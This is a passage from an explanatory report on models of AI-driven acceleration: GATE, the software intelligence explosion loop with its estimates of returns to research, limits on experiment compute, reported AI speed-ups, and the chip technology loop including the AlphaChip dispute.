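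He was unsure how the model treats falling returns to research as software nears its limits, AI getting better at research as its training runs grow, and the possibility that AI changes how quickly people build chip factories. The published equations cover the first, since growth slows as software approaches its ceiling. His second concern is justified, because AI capability has no effect on the productivity of research money in the model. The third is largely justified too. Although more output pays for more chips, more capable AI does not make it easier to expand production quickly.

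Greenblatt also noticed that GATE allocates no computation to research experiments, although he believed AI companies were using more computation for research than for training their final models or for useful work. This omission makes it harder to say whether GATE is too slow or too fast, because it leaves out both AI researchers and the limit on experiments, and including only the researchers might make software progress too fast. Greenblatt spent about three hours on the review and was not always sure what the model accounted for. He suspected no available setting would reproduce his expectations, since even the model's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his median.

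Epoch AI also published a review from an economist's point of view. The reviewer praises the model for distinguishing software, which improves all existing chips, from hardware, which improves only new ones, and for taking seriously how far human input limits both what AI can do and how quickly it improves. The main objections are to the fixed degree to which human and AI work complement each other, and to the idea that the economy accumulates digital workers. The reviewer thinks the economy accumulates algorithms and specialised equipment instead, since anyone can switch an individual copy of an AI on or off. The long list of suggested improvements does not include AI doing research.

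The limitations section of the *GATE* paper mainly discusses research outside AI. GATE holds constant all technology except AI hardware and software, so AI cannot speed up research in areas such as medicine or energy. The modellers acknowledge that this may make their growth estimates much too low. They left this research out partly because it could make growth approach infinity within a finite time. Future consumption could then be unlimited, and the method for finding the planner's best plan would break down.

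The GATE paper's proposals for future work include research outside AI, limits on training data, and shortages of energy and chip-making capacity, but not AI doing AI research. GATE assumes that AI needs only better algorithms and more computation to improve. If AI also needs data from costly experiments in the physical world, more AI researchers would help less.

Epoch AI has not announced a version that closes the gap. In the launch post, it promised a detailed technical follow-up on the model's predictions. Potlogea and Ho's essay, published three months later in June 2025, discusses how to interpret the existing model and does not change its research equations. The documentation still describes the original three parts, which cover computation, automation and production. About a year after the release, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* referred to the same model, with more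 than forty parameters.

### The case for leaving AI researchers out

Some of GATE's developers doubt that the missing loop matters much. Ege Erdil, who started the project, and Matthew Barnett, who contributed to it, argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that AI will affect the economy mostly by doing ordinary work, even after it can do research.

Erdil and Barnett's first argument uses past growth. Between 1988 and 2022, research by private companies added about 0.2 percentage points a year to US productivity growth, and public research added a similar amount. Together they made up about a fifth of the 1.9% annual growth in output per hour of work, while about half came from workers having more equipment and other capital. The US economy also spends about twenty times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett conclude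 that AI doing all kinds of work would add far more to output than AI doing only research.

In a discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* on the forum LessWrong, one of the two clarified that automating research alone would raise output by much less than automating labour in general. That could be true even if AI research determines how long takeoff lasts, because software research can be a tiny part of the economy and still decide how soon AI can do everyone else's job. In GATE's starting values, $5 billion a year of software research accompanies a 70% annual gain in the productivity of every AI chip. Software research is unusual enough that average returns to research across the whole economy are a poor guide to its effects.

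Erdil and Barnett's second argument is about the software loop. They think it would have about an even chance of accelerating on its own if researchers were the only input, but software research also needs computation for experiments. They point out that this computation and the efficiency of AI software have both grown by a factor of three to four a year, which suggests that software progress depends on computation. If so, AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would soon run short of computation for experiments.

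How soon depends on how well researchers can make up for missing computation. Oberfield and Raval estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. Erdil and Barnett think a value that low would stop a software-only acceleration before efficiency had risen tenfold. If researchers and computation have equal weight, then with an elasticity of 0.7 and a fixed number of experiments, even unlimited researchers can raise research output only about fivefold. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate for AI research itself, so they regard a software-only acceleration as unlikely but don't rule it out.

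Their third argument is that research jobs are harder to automate than they look. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, they judged that only six needed nothing beyond abstract reasoning, and those six included only one of the five most important tasks. Much of the rest involves laboratory work, coordinating with other people or running long projects. They argue that by the time AI can do all of this, it will already have taken over many jobs that are more routine.

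If Erdil and Barnett are right that ordinary work will be automated before research, the money from that automation would arrive first, and GATE's omission of AI researchers does little harm until research automation begins. But medical scientists are a poor guide to AI researchers, who work mostly on computers. Erdil and Barnett also used the language model GPT-4.5 to classify the tasks of 12 research occupations, and it classified many as requiring physical presence or complicated computer use. Only a need for physical presence would greatly delay the automation of AI research compared with other office work.

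A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, gives several reasons why AI research might be automated early. AI researchers earn high salaries, so replacing them would be worthwhile even while capable AI is expensive to run. An AI that makes frequent mistakes could be useful in research before it is useful in surgery, because an occasional brilliant idea is valuable in research, while almost every operation must go well. Few regulations require people to do the work, and AI companies have the expertise and internal records to train AI for it. The writer defers somewhat to Erdil and Barnett because they have studied the subject longer, but still thinks it more likely than not that AI research will matter most.

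The reply also points out that Erdil and Barnett say nothing about the chip technology loop. If software research ran short of computation, AI that designed better chips could relieve the shortage without first spreading through the whole economy. Governments might also prioritize research on AI, chips and weapons, even if ordinary automation would produce more output, because they compete for power.

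Companies might make a similar choice. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* raises the possibility that AI companies will concentrate on automating their own research, so that progress speeds up before most people notice. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* predicts a year or two in which public models perform well below their potential on work unrelated to AI research, because the best engineers are improving AI's research skills. GATE would wrongly show almost no acceleration in such a period, because there would be little extra output and therefore little extra money for research.

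One commenter on LessWrong thought Erdil and Barnett had mistaken why people expect research to be automated early. The commenter argued that people expect this because of the value of research, since AI researchers could go on to automate thousands of other tasks. The commenter added that people limit research in ways that more equipment cannot fix, because few people can do it, training them takes decades, and each can do only a few hours of hard thinking a day.

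Erdil and Barnett also argue that programming tools and laboratory machines have already automated large parts of research without dramatically accelerating science. A commenter on the forum reply objected that AI had only recently become good at coding and that most organisations had not yet adapted to it. Anthropic's engineers now estimate a fourfold speed-up from AI, and even a much smaller one would mean that AI can speed up research without first raising world output.

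## The software loop: AI improving AI with the chips it has

An AI company can run the software loop without extra income or new chips. Its AI systems improve its algorithms, and running the better algorithms on its existing computers gives it more or better AI researchers. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, study this loop by imagining that hardware stops growing on the day AI can do every task in AI research. They call the result a software intelligence explosion if software progress still accelerates. In reality companies would keep buying chips, which would make acceleration more likely.

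### Once round the loop

Eth and Davidson start with one AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. But ideas get harder to find. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, two AIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

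If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, two AIs finish it in a month and a half, and every later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into eight months, at which point efficiency in this toy model is infinite.

The threshold for r follows from the same arithmetic. Efficiency doubles r times whenever cumulative research doubles, so each doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Twice as many AIs share the work, which gives:

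time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1, every doubling takes equally long. If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling takes less time than the last. In the toy model, r is about 0.6 if the number of papers triples for each doubling, and about 1.7 if it rises by half.

This version assumes that twice as many AIs do twice as much useful research. If they duplicate some of each other's work, λ in the idea production function is below 1, and the factor becomes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)). The threshold for r is still 1, but the pace changes more gradually. With r at 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last if λ is 1, and 79% as long if λ is 0.5.

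The toy model covers only efficiency gains, which provide more researchers of the same quality. Better software can also make each researcher more capable. Eth and Davidson count such an improvement as a doubling if it raises the AIs' total research output as much as doubling their number would.

The loop's initial speed depends on how many AI researchers the chips can run. Training a leading model takes so much computation that the same chips could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, and in 2025 Eth and Davidson expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. But the first AI able to do all the research might think far less efficiently than a person. If it needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson suppose that the time for software to double would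 fall roughly from six months to one or two months.

A fast start can matter even if the loop then slows. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, yet software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

### What the software-only models hold fixed

Eth and Davidson hold the number of chips fixed and assume AI does all the research. They let r stay above or below 1 for a long stretch because they see no reason for software's physical limits to be only slightly above the level of the first AI researchers. Their equation leaves out experiments and the time needed to train new models, which they discuss separately.

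*How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, also holds the chips fixed, but its equations include the limits on software, so r shrinks as software approaches them. The paper's central value for r at the start is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If values across that range are equally likely on a logarithmic scale, there is a 58% chance that r starts above 1.

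The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a takeoff model at the end of 2025 and updated its forecasts in 2026. In this model, computation grows along a path that the modellers choose and AI cannot change, so software is the only technology loop. Research depends on writing code, running experiments, and research taste, which is the skill of choosing experiments worth running. Automating coding helps only as far as there is computation to test the code. An AI with better taste gets more out of each experiment, so it can keep speeding up research after coding is no longer the constraint.

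In Cunningham and colleagues' basic model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The model fixes the number of human researchers and the computation for training, and AI does whatever part of the research it can. Cunningham and colleagues can therefore ask how strong the loop is today, when AI does only some of the work.

An extended version of the model separates software for training AI from software for running it. Better training software produces smarter AI researchers, and better software for running them fits more researchers on the same chips. Having smarter researchers or more of them can improve both kinds of software, so the two kinds of progress can accelerate together even if neither would accelerate alone.

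### Estimates of r

Ege Erdil, who started GATE, worked with Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho to estimate r for five kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024):

| Software | Estimate of r | Uncertainty | Growth in efficiency ÷ growth in research input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess program | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
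| Solvers for logic problems | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

The ranges for the last four are 90% intervals. Only the one for logic solvers lies wholly above 1.

Stockfish has by far the best data. Its developers measure how much stronger each new version plays, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho convert each gain into the extra computation that would have had the same effect. The three researchers measure research input by the number of tests that developers run each day on proposed changes. Dividing the 55% annual growth in efficiency by the 23% annual growth in testing gives an r of 2.4, but fitting the idea production function to the detailed data gives 0.83.

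The gap matters because forecasters usually estimate r by this division, which is reliable only when both rates are steady. Much of Stockfish's progress came in a jump in 2020, when the program adopted a small neural network to evaluate positions. Cunningham's group also get their r of 1 by division.

Tests are an unusual measure of research because they use computation. The Stockfish figure therefore mostly measures how software responds to more experiments, which a company with a fixed number of chips may be unable to run. It is less informative about what more researchers would achieve with the same number of tests.

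For the other four kinds of software, the data are one average rate of improvement over several years and a count of the authors who published on the subject. Erdil and his co-authors start from a very wide assumption about r, with a median of 1 and a 90% range from about 0.03 to 38, and update it on that single comparison. This narrows the range a great deal, but one comparison is not enough to test whether the equation fits. A median close to 1, as for linear programming, also partly reflects their starting assumption.

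The estimates also measure different things. The vision figure is about the computation needed to train a system, and the reinforcement learning figure is about how much practice a system needs. The simplest version of the loop depends on the computation needed to run an AI researcher. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives most weight to Stockfish and concludes that the evidence for a software-only explosion is not strong, although r above 1 is very plausible. *GATE* takes its figure of 1.25 for software as a whole from the same research.

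Eth and Davidson read the evidence more optimistically. They give more weight to computer vision, which is closer to today's AI, and report that a preliminary internal Epoch AI analysis found r at least as high for language models. They then raise the estimate to account for progress that measures of training efficiency miss. Methods applied after the main training, such as fine-tuning, multiply the gains from better training, which could raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities could plausibly double it again. Before allowing for the fixed supply of chips, their best guess is that r is between about 1 and 4.

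More recent estimates show how uncertain the adjustment for later training methods is. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms for the main stage of training become 3 times as efficient each year, and two estimates for training as a whole, 3.5 times and 10 times a year. If research input grew equally fast in each case, using 3.5 instead of 3 would raise r by 14%, and using 10 would roughly double it.

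### Experiments need chips too

Most of these estimates attribute all software progress to researchers, so they are open to Erdil and Barnett's objection that it may also depend on computation for experiments. Cunningham's group cite an estimate that in 2024, 10% of OpenAI's research computation went to the final training of models it released and the rest went to experiments.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill try to quantify the problem in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. According to an automated summary posted with the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, they use annual growth of about 3.7 times for computation, 2.3 times for researchers and 3 times for algorithmic efficiency. They give computation two thirds of the weight in research and researchers one third.

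The same history of software progress can imply an explosion or a quick slowdown, depending on how chips are treated. The threshold for an explosion is 1 in each case. If researchers get all the credit for that progress, r is about 1.3. If computation gets its share, total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year, and r is just under 1. If the number of experiments then stays fixed while AI researchers multiply, only the researchers' third of the weight counts, and the loop's strength falls to about 0.3.

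The weights may also change. When researchers and experiments are hard to substitute for each other, the scarcer input gains weight, so the weight on AI researchers falls as their number grows. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's comparison of four AI companies, described in the section on the compute-centric model, was inconclusive about how easily one substitutes for the other.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software also makes experiments cheaper. If algorithms improved until a laptop could train a model like GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments on that scale. Suppose that a 1% gain in software efficiency makes experiments s% cheaper, so that a company can run s% more of them on the same chips. With Ho and Whitfill's weights, the loop's strength becomes:

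r × (1/3 + 2/3 × s)

If the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as software improves, s is 1 and the loop's strength equals r. With Ho and Whitfill's growth rates, that strength is still slightly below 1. If r were 1.25 with both inputs counted, s would need to be at least 0.7 for the loop to accelerate. If r were 2, an s of 0.25 would be enough.

The value of s depends on which experiments researchers need. Training a model as good as last year's takes much less computation every year. But companies use most of their efficiency gains to build better models, and a test at the scale of the newest model takes as much computation as before. The value could be close to 1 if ideas that work in small models reliably work in large ones, and close to 0 if researchers have to test them near full scale.

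Eth and Davidson give several reasons to expect small experiments to be enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that took less than a thousandth as much computation. AI researchers could also catch errors before running an experiment, stop it as soon as the result was clear and compare it with every earlier result. They could move to work that needs little computation, such as better prompts and better tools around existing models, or even to designing AI by hand rather than training it. These are possibilities, though, and Eth and Davidson do not measure how much computation they would save.

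They also raise a problem that experiments needing less compute would not solve. As computation grew, researchers could look for algorithms that work only at scales nobody had tried before, where the easiest discoveries were still available. With fixed chips there would be no new scales. To allow for this, they lower their best guess for r from a range of 1 to 4 to a range of 0.5 to 2.

Cunningham's group use an extreme example to show how serious this could be. Suppose AI capability equals training computation multiplied by either algorithmic quality or training computation, whichever is smaller. Better algorithms then raise capability only until their quality matches the amount of computation. After that, AI researchers could keep finding better algorithms, but capability would not rise until the company had more chips. Nobody thinks the real relationship is this strict, but any tendency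 in this direction weakens a loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips.

Researchers could learn much more from experiments inside AI companies. Cunningham's group suggest randomly varying how much labour and computation teams get, using AI in place of human labour to keep the cost down. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both.

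### The time it takes to train a successor

Even with enough computation for experiments, each new generation of AI must be trained, which can take months for the largest models. Eth and Davidson argue that companies would shorten this step. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, a company could use a factor of 10 to train a more powerful model and a factor of 3 to finish sooner. Repeating this would make each training run shorter than the last, so they expect training time to delay an explosion more than prevent it.

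However, any part of a gain used for speed can't also be used to make the model more capable. In the example, a gain worth 30 times as much computation produces a model with only 10 times as much effective training, because the remaining factor of 3 is used to shorten training. Capability therefore grows less per generation, and the loop has to be strong enough to make up for that.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, works out how much the delay matters. He defines a reproduction number, like the one used for diseases, which compares the extra research productivity from an improvement with how much harder the next improvement has become. When this number is above 1, small gains grow from one generation of AI to the next. Adding researchers or computation makes each generation's gains arrive sooner, but a small gain cannot grow by more than the reproduction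 number in each development cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, it grows by a factor of at most 2.25 in a year, however many AI researchers the company has.

### The strength of the loop in 2026

Until AI does all the research, the strength of the loop depends on how much each improvement in AI helps its researchers. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as:

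r × (rise in research effort per capability point) × (capability points per unit of software progress) > 1

Capability points are points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a unit of software progress is a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. The group put the threshold at about 15% more research effort per point and the observed figure at about 9% (see the opening section). Both numbers depend heavily on the source of each term.

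The 15% threshold is based on data about training computation. Published models trained with 2.7 times as much computation score about 6.5 points higher, and the group assume that a 2.7-fold gain in software has the same effect. With r at 1, this gives a threshold of 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so on this estimate Anthropic's software loop would be self-sustaining if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

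To get the observed figure, the group assume that AI gave engineers no clear speed-up in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run code for a programmer. One study even found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. The later figure, a fourfold speed-up, comes from a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026 with its model Claude Mythos Preview. The group spread that speed-up over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8.

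This comparison is slightly mismatched, because the survey accompanied Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. A larger problem is that engineers estimate how much faster they do their own tasks, while research also needs computation. Cunningham's group acknowledges that research output therefore rises by less than the engineers' estimated speedup.

One of their own sources allows a rough correction, since it puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has a weight of one third, a fourfold gain in its productivity raises research effort by a factor of about 1.6, or 3% a point. The strength of the loop then falls from about 0.6 to about 0.2. The fourfold figure may itself be too high. In a 2026 survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, with no allowance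 for computation, these gains come to 2% to 4% a point.

The estimate is higher if software as a whole improves tenfold a year while research input triples. In that case r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, so the observed 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But if research input has been growing tenfold a year, which is possible now that companies run far more AI on their research, the threshold rises to about 32% for software that improves threefold a year. Depending on these assumptions, estimates of the loop's strength from the same evidence range from about 0.2 to 1.2.

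The middle term can also be estimated without surveys. A more capable model does the work of several copies of a weaker one, and Cunningham's group cite research implying that one extra point on the index is equivalent to having 15% to 30% more copies. Multiplying this by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers gives the rise in research effort. For that rise to reach 15%, the share would have to be between half and all of research spending. No company publishes its share, and the group think it is probably still small compared with spending on people and experiments. This supports their view that the loop was below the threshold, although they expect the share to grow.

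The gain from each point has probably been rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped AI research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, as Cunningham's group point out. They conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration was probably not under way but could begin soon. The calculation supports the first conclusion only weakly, because changing one input within its published range can reverse it.

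### What AI companies report about their own research

AI companies have mostly published evidence on how much they use AI and how well it does particular tasks. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reported that the number of lines of code each engineer adds to the company's software per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. This increase is hard to interpret as research progress because AI may write longer code than people do, and reviewing it or deciding what to build may take as long as before.

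Favaro and Clark also compared AI's research decisions with those of human researchers. In April 2026, Mythos Preview's choices were better 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This bears more directly on the loop, because many people expect choosing what to try next to be the last part of research that AI takes over. But a model that usually makes the better choice at a single step could still make poor progress over a project of several months.

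Cunningham and colleagues found mixed results in the reports that AI companies publish with new models. On optimisation problems, such as making a program run faster, recent models generally do better than people given 8 to 40 hours. On complex debugging, the models still fail most of the time.

The share of its research computation that OpenAI uses for internal coding has increased a hundredfold. Cunningham's group count this among the best evidence for acceleration because it suggests that AI has become far more valuable in research. But the increase does not show how much faster the research goes, and it implies that research input is now growing much faster than the group's calculation assumes.

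METR tested whether more AI labour keeps producing more progress, using NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. From interviews with contributors, METR estimated that each 1% increase in training speed takes about $2,500 of human labour. AI agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars.

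The result comes from a single run on one small model. It suggests that agents quickly find the improvements that are easy for them, after which extra copies add little. If so, software improvements that let more copies run on the same chips contribute little to the loop, which then depends on AI becoming more capable. A better model could find improvements that the current one misses, but the experiment did not test that.

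Individual companies' figures also miss gains that pass between companies. Burtsev shows that AI research as a whole can become self-amplifying even when each company's own loop is too weak to do so, provided enough improvements spread through publications, shared tools and people changing jobs. He adds that fast progress is not evidence of a self-amplifying loop, since more money and chips also produce it. The loop can also become self-amplifying well before progress looks any faster.

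The acceleration might also show up in only some abilities. Cunningham's group distinguishes the narrow skills AI needs to improve algorithms from the broad skills that make it useful in most jobs. The software loop needs only the narrow skills, which are easier to train because a computer can check whether an algorithm runs faster. AI could therefore get rapidly better at improving its own training while its other abilities improve at the old pace. The loop would then not bring AI much closer to doing all human cognitive work until the narrow gains spread, and an index that averages many benchmarks would be slow to detect the acceleration.

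## The chip technology loop: AI designing better chips

The software loop weakens if research runs short of computation for experiments. AI could ease that shortage by designing chips that do more computation per dollar. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate a very roughly 65% chance that the chip technology loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, compared with 50% for the software loop (*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, 2025). Both estimates exclude human obstacles such as regulation.

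### From a new design to a better AI

Several kinds of company do chip research. Nvidia designs chips, TSMC manufactures them and develops new manufacturing processes, and ASML builds the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon.

If AI does Nvidia's research, it produces a new chip design, which according to Davidson and colleagues existing factories can often start printing within weeks. If AI does ASML's research, it produces a plan for a better machine, which has to be built and installed in a factory before it can improve any chips. The delay for TSMC's research falls between these two, since a better process may require changes to part of a factory. A better process can also raise the number of chips a factory produces, so the loop adds some quantity as well as quality. Basic materials science contributes to all three kinds of research, sometimes after very long delays.

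AI could therefore speed up chip design before the other parts of the loop. But designers can only arrange transistors that factories know how to make, so the gains from design eventually diminish without better manufacturing machines and processes.

Better chips allow both more copies of an AI and larger training runs, and the two gains multiply. Davidson and colleagues estimate that doubling the size of a training run at least doubles, and perhaps quadruples, the output of each unit of computation used to run the model. On the lower figure, chips that are twice as good provide four times as much AI labour. Researchers can also improve software by looking for algorithms suited to the new chips.

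### New chips and installed chips

A company can install better software on the chips it already owns, but it has to buy new chips to benefit from better hardware. GATE's equation for effective compute reflects this:

yearly change in effective compute = growth rate of software efficiency × existing effective compute − share of chips that wear out × existing effective compute + spending on new chips × hardware efficiency × software efficiency

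Software efficiency acts on the whole existing stock, while hardware efficiency appears only in the last term, with new spending.

Suppose a company's chips supply 100 units of computation, 30% of them wear out each year, and the company buys 30 units a year to replace them. If its software becomes twice as efficient, its effective compute doubles at once, but if new chips become twice as good at the same price, the year's purchases add 60 units instead of 30. The company then has 130 units after one year, 151 after two and 166 after three, and it approaches 200 only as the old chips wear out.

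The difference shrinks when purchases grow quickly. A company that triples its computation in a year keeps 70 of its 100 units and buys 230 more. If the new chips are twice as good, it ends the year with 530 units instead of 300, about 1.8 times as many. The leading AI companies have been expanding at roughly this pace, so they would get most of the benefit of a better chip within about a year. But in a software explosion lasting a few months, even they would rely mostly on the chips they already had.

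### Five doublings for one

The longest record of returns to chip research comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They studied Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is growth of 35% a year. They measured research input by dividing the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment by the wage of a highly educated worker, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire. The 2017 working paper version reports that this number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year.

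Bloom and his co-authors present the 18-fold increase in research needed to keep progress steady as bad news, but their figures are favorable for a feedback loop. Research effort grew 6.8% a year, doubling about every ten years, while density grew 35% a year, doubling about five times in the same period, so r is 35 / 6.8, or about 5. If AI did the research, each doubling of what a chip can do would provide at least twice as many AI researchers. Research input would then grow at least as fast as chips improved, about five times the growth rate that was enough to keep progress steady in the past.

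The estimate of r depends on which research spending counts. Weighting each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors gives only an eightfold rise in research effort and an r of about 7. The broadest measure gives a 26-fold rise and an r of about 4.6. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold rise and an r of about 2.6, but this mostly reflects the growth of Intel itself, which did 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. All three values are well above the threshold of 1.

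The loop depends on computation per dollar, which is affected by chip design and price as well as manufacturing. Transistor density depends mainly on manufacturing. Davidson's figure of 5.2 for the Full Takeoff Model uses computation per dollar and is close to the figure based on density, which makes it less likely that either result is a quirk of the measure used.

Chips have also benefited from ideas in other fields, such as materials science. Bloom et al. point out that this does not threaten their conclusion, because outside help would make chip research look more productive than it was, and they still found that its productivity fell. The bias matters more for the feedback loop. If some of the progress came from research that the data do not count, r for chip research alone is below 5, and AI that automated only chip research would produce less progress than the record suggests.

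### Why AI researchers may get less

The figure of five applies when every research input doubles, including laboratory equipment, materials and test chips. Davidson and colleagues make three rough adjustments to it. AI would supply only the thinking, which they assume makes up 60% of the inputs, so they reduce r to about 3. They then roughly double it to 6, because better chips allow more capable AI as well as more copies. Finally, they lower it to about 4, because researchers have already found the easier improvements and returns have been falling.

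The 60% weight on thinking would also change as AI researchers multiplied. Suppose thinking and equipment substitute for each other as poorly as tasks do in the Full Takeoff Model (ρ = −0.5). If thinking work rises tenfold and equipment stays the same, the weight on thinking falls from 60% to 32%, and r falls from 3 to about 1.6. After a hundredfold rise, the weight is 13% and r is about 0.65. Counting the gain in capability would raise r to about 1.3, barely above the threshold.

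This example is more pessimistic than Davidson's own view. With these weights, even unlimited AI could speed up chip research only about sixfold, while he guessed a hundredfold for the Full Takeoff Model. Equipment also would not stay fixed for years. Engineers test many designs in computer simulations, which better chips make cheaper, but physical tests are harder to speed up.

Chips also have physical limits. Davidson and colleagues estimate that computation per unit of energy could improve by about two OOMs with today's kind of chip, and by about six before reaching Landauer's limit, the least energy that ordinary computing can use to erase a bit of information. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could conceivably go further. Computing could also keep getting cheaper after energy efficiency stopped improving, because chips could become cheaper to make.

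A ceiling on chip progress weakens the loop long before progress reaches it. Suppose that, in GATE's equation for hardware, AI does all the chip research and the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to computation per dollar. With GATE's default φ of 0.077 and the λ of 0.4 from the chess evidence, r is 5.2. Without a ceiling, progress would accelerate indefinitely. With GATE's ceiling of five OOMs, it would accelerate for the first 3.7 OOMs and then slow. With a ceiling of two OOMs, acceleration would end when chips were only about 4.5 times as good as at the start.

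A high historical r guarantees a long acceleration only if chipmakers can move beyond today's kind of chip. Davidson and colleagues lower their estimate of r somewhat because experts say the current kind is nearing its limit, but they still think r is comfortably above 1.

### How the models write it

Of the models described so far, only the Full Takeoff Model closes this loop.

| Model | What determines how good chips are | Would better AI improve chips if budgets stayed the same? |
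|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Research by people and AI, with laboratory equipment | Yes |
| GATE | Money spent on hardware research | No |
| Eth and Davidson; Davidson and Houlden | Nothing, because the stock of chips is fixed | No |
| AI Futures Project | A path for computation that the modellers choose | No |
| Cunningham and colleagues, basic model | Nothing, because computation for training is fixed | No |

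As with software research, the models differ most if AI learns to do chip research before it changes the rest of the economy. Chips would then improve much faster in the Full Takeoff Model, hardly any faster in GATE, and no faster in the software-only models.

Leaving out the chip loop makes the estimated pace too low if software alone is enough for acceleration, as Eth and Davidson think possible. If software is not enough, progress could still accelerate once AI also designs chips. The AI Futures Project's use of a trend in computation is harder to interpret, because the trend already includes any chip improvements the modellers expect.

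*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) takes a more general approach, modeling research as a network of sectors in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. The model can represent better chips speeding up both software research and further chip research, and it does not require AI to take over every sector at once.

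### What AI does in chip design now

AI has so far helped most with arranging the parts of a chip. *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026) divides research into choosing a question, finding an idea, working out a design and testing it. For chips, these stages are setting a performance target, choosing an architecture, laying out and connecting billions of transistors, and checking that factories can produce reliable chips. Layout suits AI because there are too many possible arrangements to try them all, a computer can score any one of them, and simulation can supply training data.

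Oettl's slides put the time for layout and routing at "hours instead of months", without giving a measurement. They identify the remaining bottlenecks as choosing the target and architecture, and physical testing. But his formula doesn't produce these bottlenecks, because it multiplies the productivities of the four stages together, so a tenfold gain in layout would raise overall productivity tenfold. His conclusion fits better with a model in which the stages happen one after another. In that model, if layout takes a third of a project's time, even instant layout makes the project only 1.5 times as fast.

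The best-known layout system is Google's AlphaChip. It places large blocks of a chip, mostly memory, one at a time, and learns from a score based on the wire length and crowding of the finished arrangement. In a 2021 article in *Nature*, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues reported that the system took under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers on power use, speed and area. Google has since used it for several generations of TPUs, its own AI chips. By Google's own comparison, AlphaChip's layouts for one of these chips, Trillium, needed 6.2% less wire than those of human experts across the 25 blocks it placed.

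Other chip researchers dispute that AlphaChip beats existing methods. In 2023, Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested Google's open-source version on public designs. A commercial tool and simulated annealing, an optimisation method from the 1980s, generally did better. Igor Markov, who works for the chip design software company Synopsys, reached a similar conclusion in a 2024 review, and objected that Google had withheld steps and data needed to reproduce its results.

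Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied that the San Diego group had not run the published method. They said the group skipped pre-training, in which the system trains on earlier chips, used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience, and stopped before training was complete. In 2024, *Nature* reviewed the original article and let it stand with an addendum.

AlphaChip clearly produces layouts good enough for Google to manufacture. It remains unproven whether they are better than those from the best conventional software, because the outside tests departed from Google's method and Google's own tests used designs that nobody else can examine. Even if they are better, a few per cent less wire in parts of a chip would add little to computation per dollar.

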